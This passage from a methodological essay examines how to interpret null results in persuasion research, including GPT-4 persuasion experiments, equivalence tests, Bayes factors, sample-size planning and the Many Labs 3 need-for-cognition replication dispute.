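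The paper also suggests that when involved readers prefer Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments, they are responding only to how desirable the promised results are, since changing the likelihood of those results had no effect. But the experiment never varied desirability, so it can't show that desirability has a larger effect than likelihood. The researchers recommend an experiment that varies desirability alone, but it would have to vary both, with enough people to compare the two effects.

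### Four ways for GPT-4 to make the same case

Argyle and colleagues ran two online experiments in the United States in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and the other with 1,819 people on how schools should handle teachers' social and political views. In each, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, tried to move people away from the position they held at the start. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four strategies or to a control condition about board games:

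- A generic message presented the strongest case that GPT-4 could make for the public at large.
- A microtargeted message did the same, but GPT-4 also received the person's demographic details and political views and tailored the message to them.
- In a direct conversation of six turns, GPT-4 presented arguments and responded to the person's replies.
- In a motivational interview, also of six turns, GPT-4 asked questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds. The researchers told it not to introduce new arguments.

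They expected persuasion to increase in that order. Tailoring should help because people respond to reasons that fit their own values, and conversation should help because it makes people think more about the content.

Participants answered the same three policy questions before and after, and the researchers averaged the answers. Compared with the control conditions, the strategies generally moved people about 2.5 to 4 points toward GPT-4's position, where a point is 1 percent of the scale. Only the motivational interview on immigration had no significant effect. The strategies did not rank in the expected order. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation worked about equally well, and the motivational interview was often the weakest.

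Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept the arguments similar across the four strategies, so the strategies' similar effects don't show that the content of an AI's message hardly matters. To check that the arguments were similar, they had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, summarize in one sentence the core argument each participant received. They then converted the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning and plotted them. The summaries from different strategies overlapped heavily, while the full texts formed separate clusters, so the strategies differed mostly in presentation. This check compares what the arguments were about and doesn't grade their quality, but it gives no sign that the reasons were better in one strategy than in another.

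The GPT-4 study's null result concerns tailoring and conversation, so it doesn't measure the effect of argument quality. If anything, strategies that use the same reasons should persuade about equally well if persuasion depends mostly on those reasons. Argyle and colleagues lean toward this interpretation when they write that their results mirror earlier work suggesting that "the content quality of persuasive arguments is more important" than tailoring or elaboration. But their experiment can't confirm it, because they never compared good arguments with bad ones. The same pattern would appear if people were responding to GPT-4's confident tone, provided that the tone was similar across the strategies.

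The result also challenges the ELM less than it seems to. According to the theory, more thinking makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. If GPT-4's arguments were of middling strength, getting people to think harder about them might have little average effect on persuasion. Testing the theory would require strong and weak versions of both the single message and the conversation.

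### The intervals between strategies

Argyle and colleagues say that their design had good power to detect differences of 2 points or more between strategies. A later analysis in the same article puts the figure at about 1.5 points. Their main graph shows 95 percent intervals for each strategy against the control conditions but not for the differences between strategies. Readers can roughly estimate the width of those missing intervals from the stated power.

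If "sufficient power" means the usual 80 percent, a detectable difference of 1.5 points implies a standard error of about 0.54 points (1.5 / 2.8) and a 95 percent interval extending about 1.05 points either side of the observed difference. If the detectable difference is 2 points, the interval extends about 1.4 points either side. So even if two strategies had the same observed effect, the true difference between them could plausibly be a point in either direction. If their observed effects differed by half a point, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 1.6 at best.

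Each strategy had just over 300 people in each experiment, about ten times as many as the 30 who read each version of the Nijmegen arguments. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the intervals are about three times narrower in standard deviations. They are narrow enough to rule out that tailoring or conversation doubled the persuasive effect of a generic message that moved people by 3 points, but not that either increased it by a quarter.

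Larger studies suggest that some differences exist. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues collected nearly 77,000 responses across 707 political issues. They found that personalization made a smaller difference than methods such as extra training for persuasion, which raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. The University of Oxford's summary of this research, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), reports that conversations were significantly more persuasive than static messages. The models and issues differed from those in the GPT-4 study, so these results don't prove that Argyle and colleagues missed a real effect. Argyle and colleagues do warn that longer conversations might give different results.

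Where an interval lies matters as well as how wide it is. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), an earlier test of GPT-4, found that tailored messages moved people by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.226). These figures imply a 95 percent interval for the advantage of tailoring of about −3.6 to 0.8 points. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from tailoring, but tailoring may still have made the messages substantially less persuasive.

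### Deciding what is too small to matter

Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on the smallest difference that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) ask researchers to justify this threshold in advance on practical, clinical or economic grounds.

Choosing a threshold is often awkward. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied whether people are harder to persuade after reading that ChatGPT is biased against their party. Participants then talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The researchers planned the study around a 25 percent reduction in persuasion, which they took to be a *d* of 0.15, and admit that there is no scientific justification for that number. I think stating an arbitrary threshold is still much better than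 having none, because readers can disagree with it and check the result against their own.

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 16 to 40 percent. The interval excludes zero, so the warning did have an effect. But it also includes reductions smaller than the 25 percent the researchers had planned for, so the study did not establish that the effect was that large. Showing that an effect exists is separate from showing that it is big enough to matter or too small to matter.

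For the last of these, researchers use an equivalence test. An ordinary test asks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out differences as large as the smallest effect of interest, in either direction. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent error rate, and it succeeds if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive thresholds. (The interval is 90 percent because each of the two tests leaves 5 percent on its own side.)

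If the threshold were 1.5 points and two of GPT-4's strategies had an observed difference of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.54, the 90 percent interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.3. That is within the band of −1.5 to 1.5, so the strategies would count as equivalent by this standard. With an observed difference of 0.8 points, the interval would reach 1.7. The result would then be inconclusive, because the difference would not be significant but a difference larger than the threshold could not be ruled out.

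The Nijmegen study would be unlikely to pass any reasonable equivalence test, because passing would require treating a medium-sized effect as negligible. Even if average attitudes after strong and weak arguments had been identical, the 90 percent interval for the difference would extend 0.43 standard deviations either side of zero. Among the involved students alone, it would extend about 0.6.

Researchers can also report the smallest threshold at which the test would have succeeded. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does this for its own null results, but treats the figures as "exclusion bounds" and not as proof of equivalence, because the threshold comes from the data. This distinction is sensible because readers can use a bound of 0.43 standard deviations to see which effects are unlikely and decide for themselves whether the remaining ones matter. It would be misleading for the researcher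 to adopt 0.43 as the threshold afterwards and announce that the arguments were equally persuasive.

A sensible threshold for argument quality is a share of the total persuasion. Suppose a message moves people by 3 points when its arguments are strong, and researchers show that weak arguments do at most 1.5 points worse. Up to half of the persuasion could still depend on the quality of the reasons, so the result would barely support the non-rational reading. A threshold of half a point would be more convincing. The test can be one-sided, because only a large advantage for strong arguments would count against the non-rational reading.

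### Evidence for exactly zero

Some researchers prefer a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of no effect means the data were five times as likely if the effect was zero as under the alternative hypothesis. Unlike a *p*-value, a Bayes factor can count as evidence for the null hypothesis.

To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must specify what the alternative hypothesis predicts, and Patra and Jha stress that the answer depends on this choice. Suppose the observed difference in the Nijmegen study was exactly zero, the best case for the null hypothesis, and the alternative is a bell curve of possible true effects centered on zero. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.2, so that most of the effects it allows are small, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is about 1.3. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 2.2, and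 with a standard deviation of 1 it is 4. The same data from 60 students seem to provide more evidence for no effect when the alternative predicts larger effects, because large effects are easier to rule out.

Even with more data, the Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes assumed under the alternative hypothesis. If two of GPT-4's strategies had identical estimated effects and the standard error of the difference was 0.54 points, the Bayes factor in favor of no difference would be about 3 if the alternative assumed differences of around 1.5 points, and about 9 if it assumed differences of around 5 points. The first alternative is much more realistic, since the strategies moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points in total. A report of strong Bayesian evidence for a null result should always include the effect sizes assumed under the alternative.

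Patra and Jha also distinguish evidence that an effect is exactly zero from evidence that it is negligible. The non-rational reading requires only a negligible effect. If strong arguments were 0.1 points more persuasive than weak ones, the null hypothesis would be false, but nobody would conclude that argument quality explained why people had changed their minds. Conversely, a Bayes factor in the Nijmegen study may favor zero over very large effects without providing much evidence about moderate ones. An equivalence test, or a Bayes factor that compares negligible effects with larger ones, fits the question better.

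### How many people an AI study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether the quality of an AI's arguments accounts for half of its persuasive effect. The message with strong arguments moves people by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the researchers want to detect a difference of 1.5 points. If opinions on the issue have a standard deviation of 25 points, that difference is a *d* of 1.5 / 25, or 0.06.

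Detecting a standardized difference *d* with 80 percent power takes about 2 × (2.8 / *d*)² people per group, or about 4,360 when *d* is 0.06. Halving the difference quadruples the number. A study with 300 people per group would usually get a nonsignificant result, even if half of the persuasion came from better arguments.

A pre-test can greatly reduce the required sample sizes. Most of the variation in people's final opinions comes from differences that existed before they read anything. If researchers measure opinions beforehand, they can adjust for the part of this variation that the first answer predicts. When the answers before and after reading have a correlation of *r*, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 36% of its original size.

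| True difference between strong and weak arguments | Cohen's *d* | People per group without a pre-test | People per group with a pre-test (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.12 | 1,090 | 390 |
| 1.5 points | 0.06 | 4,360 | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 0.04 | 9,800 | 3,530 |

Subtracting the first answer from the second, as Argyle and colleagues did, works nearly as well as adjusting for the first answer when the correlation between the two is high. In the example with a difference of 1.5 points, subtraction requires about 1,740 people per group, compared with 1,570 for adjustment. With a correlation of 0.5, subtraction doesn't reduce the required sample, while adjustment still reduces it by a quarter.

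Showing that there is no difference takes slightly more people than detecting one. If strong and weak arguments were equally persuasive, an equivalence test with a threshold of 1.5 points would need about 4,760 people per group for 80 percent power, or 1,710 with the same pre-test. With the stricter threshold of half a point, the test would need nine times as many.

The example uses a fairly noisy measure, and researchers can sometimes get a more precise one. The statistical power that Argyle and colleagues report implies that individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of only about 7 to 9 points. With that little noise, roughly 300 to 570 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 points. Averaging answers to three questions about the same issue probably reduced the noise by evening out some careless answers.

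But the benefit of a pre-test depends on who takes part. DiGiuseppe and Robison planned for earlier answers and other information to explain half of the variation in final opinions. Their model explained only about 16 percent, even with the topic and the experimental conditions included. One likely reason is that they kept only people who agreed at least moderately with a misconception, so the pre-test scores covered just the top three points of a five-point scale. Studies of AI persuasion often select people this way because those who already agree don't need persuading. If a pre-test explained 16 percent of the variation in the earlier example, detecting a difference of 1.5 points would still take about 3,660 people per group.

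## Need for cognition and argument quality: a failed replication and its repair

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys thinking hard, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who score high will think more about a message, so the quality of its arguments should matter more to them. Researchers can therefore find that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones and still get a null result, if the gap is no bigger among high scorers. A large replication in 2016 got this kind of null result, and the psychologists who disputed it later tested their explanation.

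### A classic result shrinks

In the original study, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) invited students who had scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition and gave them strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. The students then rated the arguments and said how persuasive they found them. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) reports a partial eta squared of 0.59 for argument quality for the original study, which corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 2.4.

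The study also found that the argument-quality effect differed between the two kinds of student, an interaction with a partial eta squared of 0.17. If the four groups were about equal in size, strong arguments had an advantage of roughly 3.3 standard deviations among students high in need for cognition and 1.5 among those low in it.

Many Labs 3 mainly tested whether psychology experiments give different results at the start and end of a semester. Twenty research teams in the United States and Canada ran the same session of ten experiments, and the analysis of the argument-quality experiment covered 2,365 students. They too rated the strong arguments higher, but partial eta squared was only 0.033, a *d* of about 0.37. There was no sign of the interaction (*p* = 0.72), and the 95 percent interval for its partial eta squared had an upper limit of 0.002.

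All of these figures come from ratings of the arguments. The outcome in Many Labs 3 was the average of five questions about the article, which is closer to a manipulation check than to a measure of persuasion and has the same circularity. The 1983 study found a similar pattern in attitudes. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook page, reports that students high in the trait liked the exam more after strong arguments than after weak ones, and that the others were less sensitive to the difference. But the replication didn't analyze attitudes, so it can't show that bad arguments persuade people high in need for cognition as easily as anyone else.

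An upper limit of 0.002 on partial eta squared also allows a larger interaction than it may seem to. When half of the readers get strong arguments and half get weak ones, the argument-quality effect changes by about twice the square root of partial eta squared, here 0.09, for each standard deviation of need for cognition. The data therefore allow an effect of 0.46 among students one standard deviation above the average on the trait and 0.28 among students one standard deviation below it. This rules out anything like the 1983 interaction, but the first group could still be more than one and a half times as responsive to argument quality as the second.

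Ebersole and colleagues checked several other explanations. They had cut the questionnaire to six questions to save time, and its reliability (how consistently the questions agree) was 0.67, compared with the 0.87 reported for the full version. Lower reliability hides part of any interaction with the trait, but this drop would reduce the variation that the interaction accounts for by only about a quarter. They also repeated the analysis with only the top and bottom thirds of need-for-cognition scores, as in 1983, and again found no interaction (*p* = 0.29). Sites with a stronger argument-quality effect tended, if anything, to have a weaker interaction, which is evidence against the possibility that the effect was too weak for need for cognition to change it much.

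### Twenty sites and one effect

The site results show how often a real effect can look like a null. The argument-quality effect was significant at nine of the 20 sites. Someone who read these as 20 separate papers would probably call the evidence mixed, and might look for what distinguished the nine universities with significant results.

The sites' results probably differed only by chance. The sites averaged about 118 students each in this experiment, and a study of that size has about a 51 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.37. So about ten of the 20 sites should have found a significant effect even if the true effect was identical everywhere, and any two sites would disagree about significance about half the time.

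Many Labs 3 also tested directly whether the sites differed. The statistic *Q* adds up how far the sites' results fall from their common average, relative to each site's chance error. With 20 sites, *Q* should be about 19 if the results vary only by chance, and here it was 12.6 (*p* = 0.86). The test could miss modest differences, but it gives no reason to suspect any.

Journals that prefer significant results would make the problem worse. A site with 118 students needs an observed *d* of about 0.37 to reach significance, so every significant result would be at least as large as the true effect. Those results would average about 0.51, some 40 percent above the true effect. Anyone who relied on the 1983 estimate, a *d* of 2.4, would be even further off and would think ten students were enough to detect the effect.

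If the true effect of argument quality were 0.37, a study with 118 people would therefore have about a 50% chance of producing a null result. That effect is respectable for persuasion research, and much larger than the differences that studies of AI messages usually have to detect.

### Why interactions need so many people

The interaction is harder to detect than the argument-quality effect itself. Suppose *N* people divide equally into four groups, high and low in need for cognition, each reading strong or weak arguments. Researchers estimate the average argument-quality effect by comparing two halves of the sample, with a standard error of 2/√*N* standard deviations. They estimate the interaction by calculating the argument-quality effect separately for people high and low in need for cognition, then subtracting one from the other.

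Each of these two effects is estimated from only half of the people, so its standard error is √2 times that of the average effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to 4/√*N*, twice the standard error of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

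| What researchers want to detect | Effect among people high and low in need for cognition | Total people for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| Average argument-quality effect of 0.4 | 0.4 on average | 196 |
| Difference of 0.4 between the two effects | 0.6 and 0.2 | 784 |
| Difference of 0.2 between the two effects | 0.5 and 0.3 | 3,136 |

The last row is often the realistic one. In *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, participants rated features of a shower foam that the researchers had promoted with either strong or weak arguments. The gap in ratings between strong and weak arguments was 2.61 points in a condition meant to make people care about accuracy and 1.91 in one meant to make them care about connecting with others. The difference, 0.70, is less than a third of the average gap. *Social values as arguments* found something similar for need for cognition itself. The plausibility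 of an argument had a clear effect on agreement, and each extra standard deviation of need for cognition strengthened that effect by only about 14 percent. Detecting an interaction one third as large as the average effect takes 36 times the sample needed to detect the average effect.

Even Many Labs 3 was not much larger than it needed to be. It had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction half as large as its argument-quality effect, using each student's exact need-for-cognition score. Splitting students into a high and a low half would have discarded information and reduced that chance to about 60 percent.

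Testing for this interaction in AI persuasion studies requires impractically large samples. If strong arguments from a model beat weak ones by a *d* of 0.06, as in the earlier example, detecting the difference takes about 8,700 people in total. Detecting an interaction with need for cognition half as large would take about 140,000, nearly twice the number of responses that Hackenburg and colleagues collected. A good pre-test could reduce that to about 50,000. A typical study that finds no interaction with need for cognition therefore provides almost no evidence about whether one exists.

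An experiment can also use fewer participants by showing everyone both strong and weak arguments, as the shower foam experiment did with fewer than 170 people. Comparing each person's responses to the two kinds removes much of the variation between people. But readers who see both kinds side by side may notice weaknesses they would otherwise have missed.

### The repair

Petty and Cacioppo replied to Many Labs 3 in a 2016 commentary, *Methodological choices have predictable consequences in replicating studies on motivation to think*. They drew on earlier research to point out limitations in the replication's method. If earlier studies show which procedures make people think, a replication that departs from those procedures may find a smaller effect for reasons the theory predicts.

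Petty's later commentary, *The importance of exact conceptual replications* (2018), argues more generally that matching the original study's concepts can be as important as copying its operational details. For example, a replicator could reprint an argument from 1983 word for word, but if students no longer found it strong, the manipulation would be weaker. This is a reasonable worry about Many Labs 3, where the gap in ratings between strong and weak arguments, measured in standard deviations, was less than a sixth of its original size.

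Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of the suspected faults in 2017 by comparing the Many Labs 3 protocol with a version they revised to follow what they considered best practice. The revised protocol reproduced the original interaction between need for cognition and argument quality, and the Many Labs 3 protocol again did not. This is what one would expect if the method caused the failed replication.

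The original replicators then tested the repair in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017), running Luttrell and colleagues' comparison again at nine sites with 1,219 people. With the revised protocol they found the interaction (*p* < 0.001), but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated. Its *f*² (the variation an effect accounts for divided by the unexplained variation, which for small effects is almost the same as partial eta squared) was 0.025, with a 95 percent interval from 0.006 to 0.056. The corresponding figure for the 1983 interaction is about 0.20, eight times as large.

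So the prediction held in the follow-up. An *f*² of 0.025 means that the argument-quality effect grew by about 0.32 standard deviations for each standard deviation of need for cognition, which is not trivial. But a study like the one in 1983, with about 114 students from the top and bottom thirds, would have had only about a 45 percent chance of detecting an interaction of this size, and any significant estimate from it would have been too large. That can explain some of the shrinkage, but probably not all of it, because the 1983 estimate is nearly three standard errors above what the follow-up implies. The original strong and weak arguments may have differed more in quality, or the students' ratings may have varied less, which would make the same difference in points larger in standard deviations.

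It is less clear whether the revised protocol is better than the old one. The difference between them was not significant (*p* = 0.135), and Luttrell and colleagues' estimate of it fell outside the follow-up's 95 percent interval. The nonsignificant result doesn't show that the old method was adequate, because testing whether an interaction differs between two protocols requires even more statistical power than testing for the interaction itself.

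The test settles little. If about half of the participants went through each protocol, and if the difference favored the revised one, a rough calculation from the *p*-value implies that need for cognition strengthened the argument-quality effect by about 0.17 standard deviations more under the revised protocol, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.40. That interval includes both zero, which would mean that the protocols did not differ, and 0.32, which would mean that the old protocol produced no interaction at all.

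Some further evidence favors the revised protocol. Its interval for the interaction starts at 0.006, above the Many Labs 3 interval, which ends at 0.002. But the two studies used different sites and took place years apart, so the protocol may not be the only reason for the gap. Ebersole and colleagues recommend the revised protocol, with large samples, for future work. This is sensible, since researchers can choose the more promising of two methods without proof that it is better.

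A reader who looks up the study may miss all of this, because its page in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, lists only Many Labs 3 and records the outcome as "mixed".

### When blaming the method is fair

Researchers can nearly always find some feature of a failed replication to blame for the result. *An open review of Many Labs 3*, a blog post on the project's manuscript, describes the response "maybe there were moderators" as speculation for future testing. A moderator is anything that changes the size of an effect, as need for cognition is supposed to do here. The review adds that the results varied little across sites and task orders, which should make people more skeptical of such explanations.

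That is a good reply to someone who blames one university's students or the week before finals, but not to Petty and Cacioppo, because every site used the same protocol. A fault in the protocol would weaken the interaction everywhere, so comparing sites wouldn't reveal it. The only way to find it is to change the protocol and rerun the experiment, as Luttrell and colleagues did.

Some proposed faults are easier to rule out. One is inattention. Although 37 percent of participants in Many Labs 3 failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, failing it did not reliably change the results of this experiment. The students also rated strong arguments higher than weak ones, so at least some of them must have read the arguments. Another proposed fault is that students had learned about the elaboration likelihood model in their introductory psychology course. Ebersole and colleagues reply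 that the results should then have changed over the semester as more students reached that lecture, and they didn't. A third is that the exam proposal concerned the students' own university and so made everyone think. That can't by itself explain why the results differ, because by the replicators' account the 1983 students had read about their own university too.

Blaming the method is fair when the critic names a specific fault, predicts what will happen without it, and collects new data that could prove the prediction wrong. Luttrell and colleagues met this standard, because a failure to produce the interaction with their revised protocol would have counted against their explanation. *Recruitment strategies bias sampling and shape replicability* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2024) did the same for recruitment, a source of error that few people had considered. In experiments with 1,009 students, changing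 how researchers advertised a study changed which students were drawn to it, and sometimes whether an effect replicated. Advertisements that promise an interesting task could plausibly attract people who like thinking, which would be a problem for a study of need for cognition.

Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that replicators should share this burden, because journals often expect researchers who report a new effect to test competing explanations for it. This is reasonable up to a point, since Many Labs 3 could have included a longer questionnaire or a second set of arguments at a few sites. But replicators can't test every explanation that critics might think of later, and critics usually know best which ones they find plausible.

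Critics of a replication's method should also expect to be wrong fairly often. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) retested ten findings whose original researchers had raised concerns about a replication's design before it began. Only one of those ten replications had found a significant effect. The team revised the protocols, put them through peer review and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. The revised protocol for the need for cognition study did produce the predicted interaction, but the results across all ten cases are a reason not to assume that an untested repair would work.

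The explanation becomes unfalsifiable when critics accept the method only if it produces the predicted result. The circularity that O'Keefe criticized in the elaboration likelihood model makes this tempting. *A Validity-Based Framework for Understanding Replication in Psychology* (Fabrigar, Wegener and Petty, 2020) sorts possible reasons for failed replications under four classic kinds of validity, one of which is whether a procedure captures the concept it is meant to. Such a checklist can suggest faults to test, but it can't show that any of them caused a particular null result, and a long enough list will include a possible explanation for any failure.

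One protection is to agree beforehand on what would count as failure. *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies* (Lakens, 2022) describes a replication of work on whether understanding a sentence about movement affects how quickly people move. The original authors took part, and the team decided in advance that effects below 50 milliseconds would be negligible. The original experiments had tested 44, 70 and 72 people. The replication tested 1,278, and its median effects were all close to zero and within the negligible range. After that, the original authors would find it hard to blame the method.

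The same standard applies to people who defend the role of reasons against a null result from an AI study. They can check the sample size and look for a ceiling effect in the existing data. If they think participants skimmed the model's arguments, they need to rerun the study with some people reading under the original conditions and others under conditions that make them read closely. They should also say in advance how large an argument-quality effect they expect among the close readers, and recruit enough people to detect a difference in that effect between the two groups. If close reading makes no difference in a study that could have detected one, skimming was not the explanation.

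## Involvement, and the classic finding that is now being replicated

People have more reason to check the arguments for a policy that will affect them than for one that will affect only strangers, so the elaboration likelihood model predicts a larger argument-quality effect when involvement is high. Petty and Cacioppo's best-known experiments test this by varying where or when a proposed exam would start.

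In 1979, Petty and Cacioppo gave students strong or weak arguments for a senior comprehensive exam. They told some students that the exam was proposed for their own university, and others that it was for a distant one they hardly knew. According to *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989), students whose own university might adopt the exam were more persuaded by strong arguments than the others were, and had more favorable thoughts. They were less persuaded by weak arguments, and had more unfavorable thoughts. High stakes widened the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments, but didn't make students easier or harder to persuade in general.

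### Next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied the date of the policy change instead of the place. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that they would be rating the broadcast quality of policy statements for campus radio. Every student heard the same speaker argue that seniors should have to pass an exam in their major. Half had read that the university's changes would start the following year, and the other half had read that they would start in ten years.

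The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments and their supposed source. The strong arguments relied on statistics and other data, while the weak ones relied more on quotations, opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic job. Students were told the report came from either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. This made eight groups of about 18 students each. The table gives their average attitudes, in units of roughly one standard deviation. A control group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

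| Start of the exam | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Argument-quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years | Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the two sources, the argument-quality effect was 1.11 among the involved students, who heard that the exam could start next year, and 0.34 among the uninvolved students. The source had a larger effect on the uninvolved students, among whom the commission's advantage over the high school class was 0.71, compared with 0.12 among the involved students.

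Uninvolved students who heard the commission's report liked the exam more than the control group did, whether the arguments were strong or weak, and the two versions were only 0.15 apart. If a chatbot had produced this result, it would be tempting to conclude that AI persuades people without giving them reasons. In this case the persuader was a man on a tape in 1981. (Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so even the persuasion is uncertain.)

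Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online guide, says that the less involved participants "followed the speaker's prestige instead" of the arguments. The data don't establish that they ignored the arguments. The reported test statistics imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 0.8 for the argument-quality effect among uninvolved students, so they may have responded to quality quite strongly. The evidence is better that they responded less than the involved students did, since the two effects differed by 0.77, with an interval from about 0.15 to 1.4.

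Involvement made no difference to how many arguments the Missouri students could recall, even though argument quality affected the attitudes of involved and uninvolved students very differently. This is a problem for AI studies that use a memory question as an attention check. Both groups would have done about equally well on such a question, because people can remember what a message said without judging whether it was any good.

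### More arguments or better ones

People can also respond to how many arguments a message contains. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave participants either six arguments or two, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the communicator's likability didn't affect how much they changed. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice the number of arguments without thinking about any of them, so the result doesn't show that these participants weighed the content.

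In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments separately, giving students three or nine arguments that were either strong or weak. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) report that students who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Involved and uninvolved students differed especially widely in their responses to nine weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the number of arguments impressed the uninvolved students, while the involved students examined the arguments and were put off by them.

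Judging a message by its number of arguments is somewhat reasonable. Wood and colleagues point out that people may have learned from experience that strong messages tend to be longer and more detailed. If so, length is real but weak evidence of quality, and a persuader can easily lengthen a message without improving it.

A language model can write nine arguments almost as easily as three. If the strong and weak versions of its message have the same number of arguments, readers who judge a message by how many arguments it has will respond to both equally, and the study will find no argument-quality effect. If the model pads the weak version with extra arguments, that version could persuade these readers more. Researchers should therefore keep the number of arguments constant, or vary it separately from quality, as Petty and Cacioppo did.

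### Outcomes, values and impressions

Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis combined 38 studies of involvement and persuasion. They argued that researchers had used the word for three different things:

- Outcome-relevant involvement means that the issue affects something a person hopes to achieve soon, such as graduating. The exam experiments varied this.
- Value-relevant involvement means that the issue is tied to a person's lasting values, as abortion is for many people. Researchers usually measured it by asking people about their existing views.
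- Impression-relevant involvement means that people expect others to judge the opinion they express, for instance because they will have to discuss it.

The table shows how much more the highly involved people were persuaded than the less involved ones, in standard deviations. A negative number means the highly involved people were persuaded less. Subtracting the result for weak arguments from the result for strong ones shows how much involvement enlarged the argument-quality effect.

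| Type of involvement | After strong arguments | After weak arguments | Increase in the argument-quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.57 |
| Value-relevant | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| Impression-relevant | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

Only the first row shows the pattern from the exam experiments. People whose values were at stake resisted both kinds of message, although they resisted strong arguments less. The 0.30 is less reliable than the 0.57 because it depends heavily on comparisons between studies, most of which used arguments that weren't written to be weak. The impression-relevant row covers only five studies. Johnson and Eagly think people who expect to defend their opinion stay near the middle, where they are less exposed to criticism.

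Petty and Cacioppo had treated the first two types as the same thing. They acknowledged that their predictions might fail when an issue was "intimately associated with central values", but saw this as a case of very intense personal interest. Johnson and Eagly think values work differently, because values motivate people to defend what they already believe. In a 1990 reply, Petty and Cacioppo defended a single concept of involvement, and Johnson and Eagly answered in the same journal.

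The meta-analysis can't settle this disagreement, because the two research traditions also differed in their topics. The studies of values mostly used public controversies that participants knew a lot about. Sixteen of the 20 studies of outcomes used college issues, 11 of them the comprehensive exam, and only one used a social policy question. Prior knowledge could therefore explain part of the difference. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation, argues that outcome-relevant involvement makes people process a message impartially only when they know little about the topic. Its two experiments found some support for the idea that involvement leads to impartial processing.

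Johnson and Eagly suspect that the classic pattern holds mainly when people are forming an opinion for the first time. *The Effects of Argument Quality and Involvement Type on Attitude Formation* (2007), by Park and colleagues, addresses the same distinction between forming and changing attitudes, and tests the predictions of dual-process models such as the ELM against those of the older theory behind the research on values. Most AI studies try to change opinions about familiar political issues, so the evidence from the exam experiments may not carry over to them.

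### Who found the effect

Johnson and Eagly noticed that, among the 20 studies of outcome-relevant involvement, those by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues showed the predicted pattern much more clearly than the others. They grouped these studies with one co-written by another researcher who had trained at Ohio State University, and compared the group with the rest.

In the Ohio State group, involvement raised persuasion by 0.56 standard deviations after strong arguments and lowered it by 0.58 after weak ones, which enlarged the argument-quality effect by 1.14. For the other researchers, involvement raised persuasion by an average of 0.14 after strong arguments and 0.01 after weak ones, which enlarged the effect by 0.13. If those two averages are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for this increase runs from about −0.1 to 0.36. The interval excludes the overall figure of 0.57,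 so small samples alone are unlikely to explain why the other laboratories found such a small increase.

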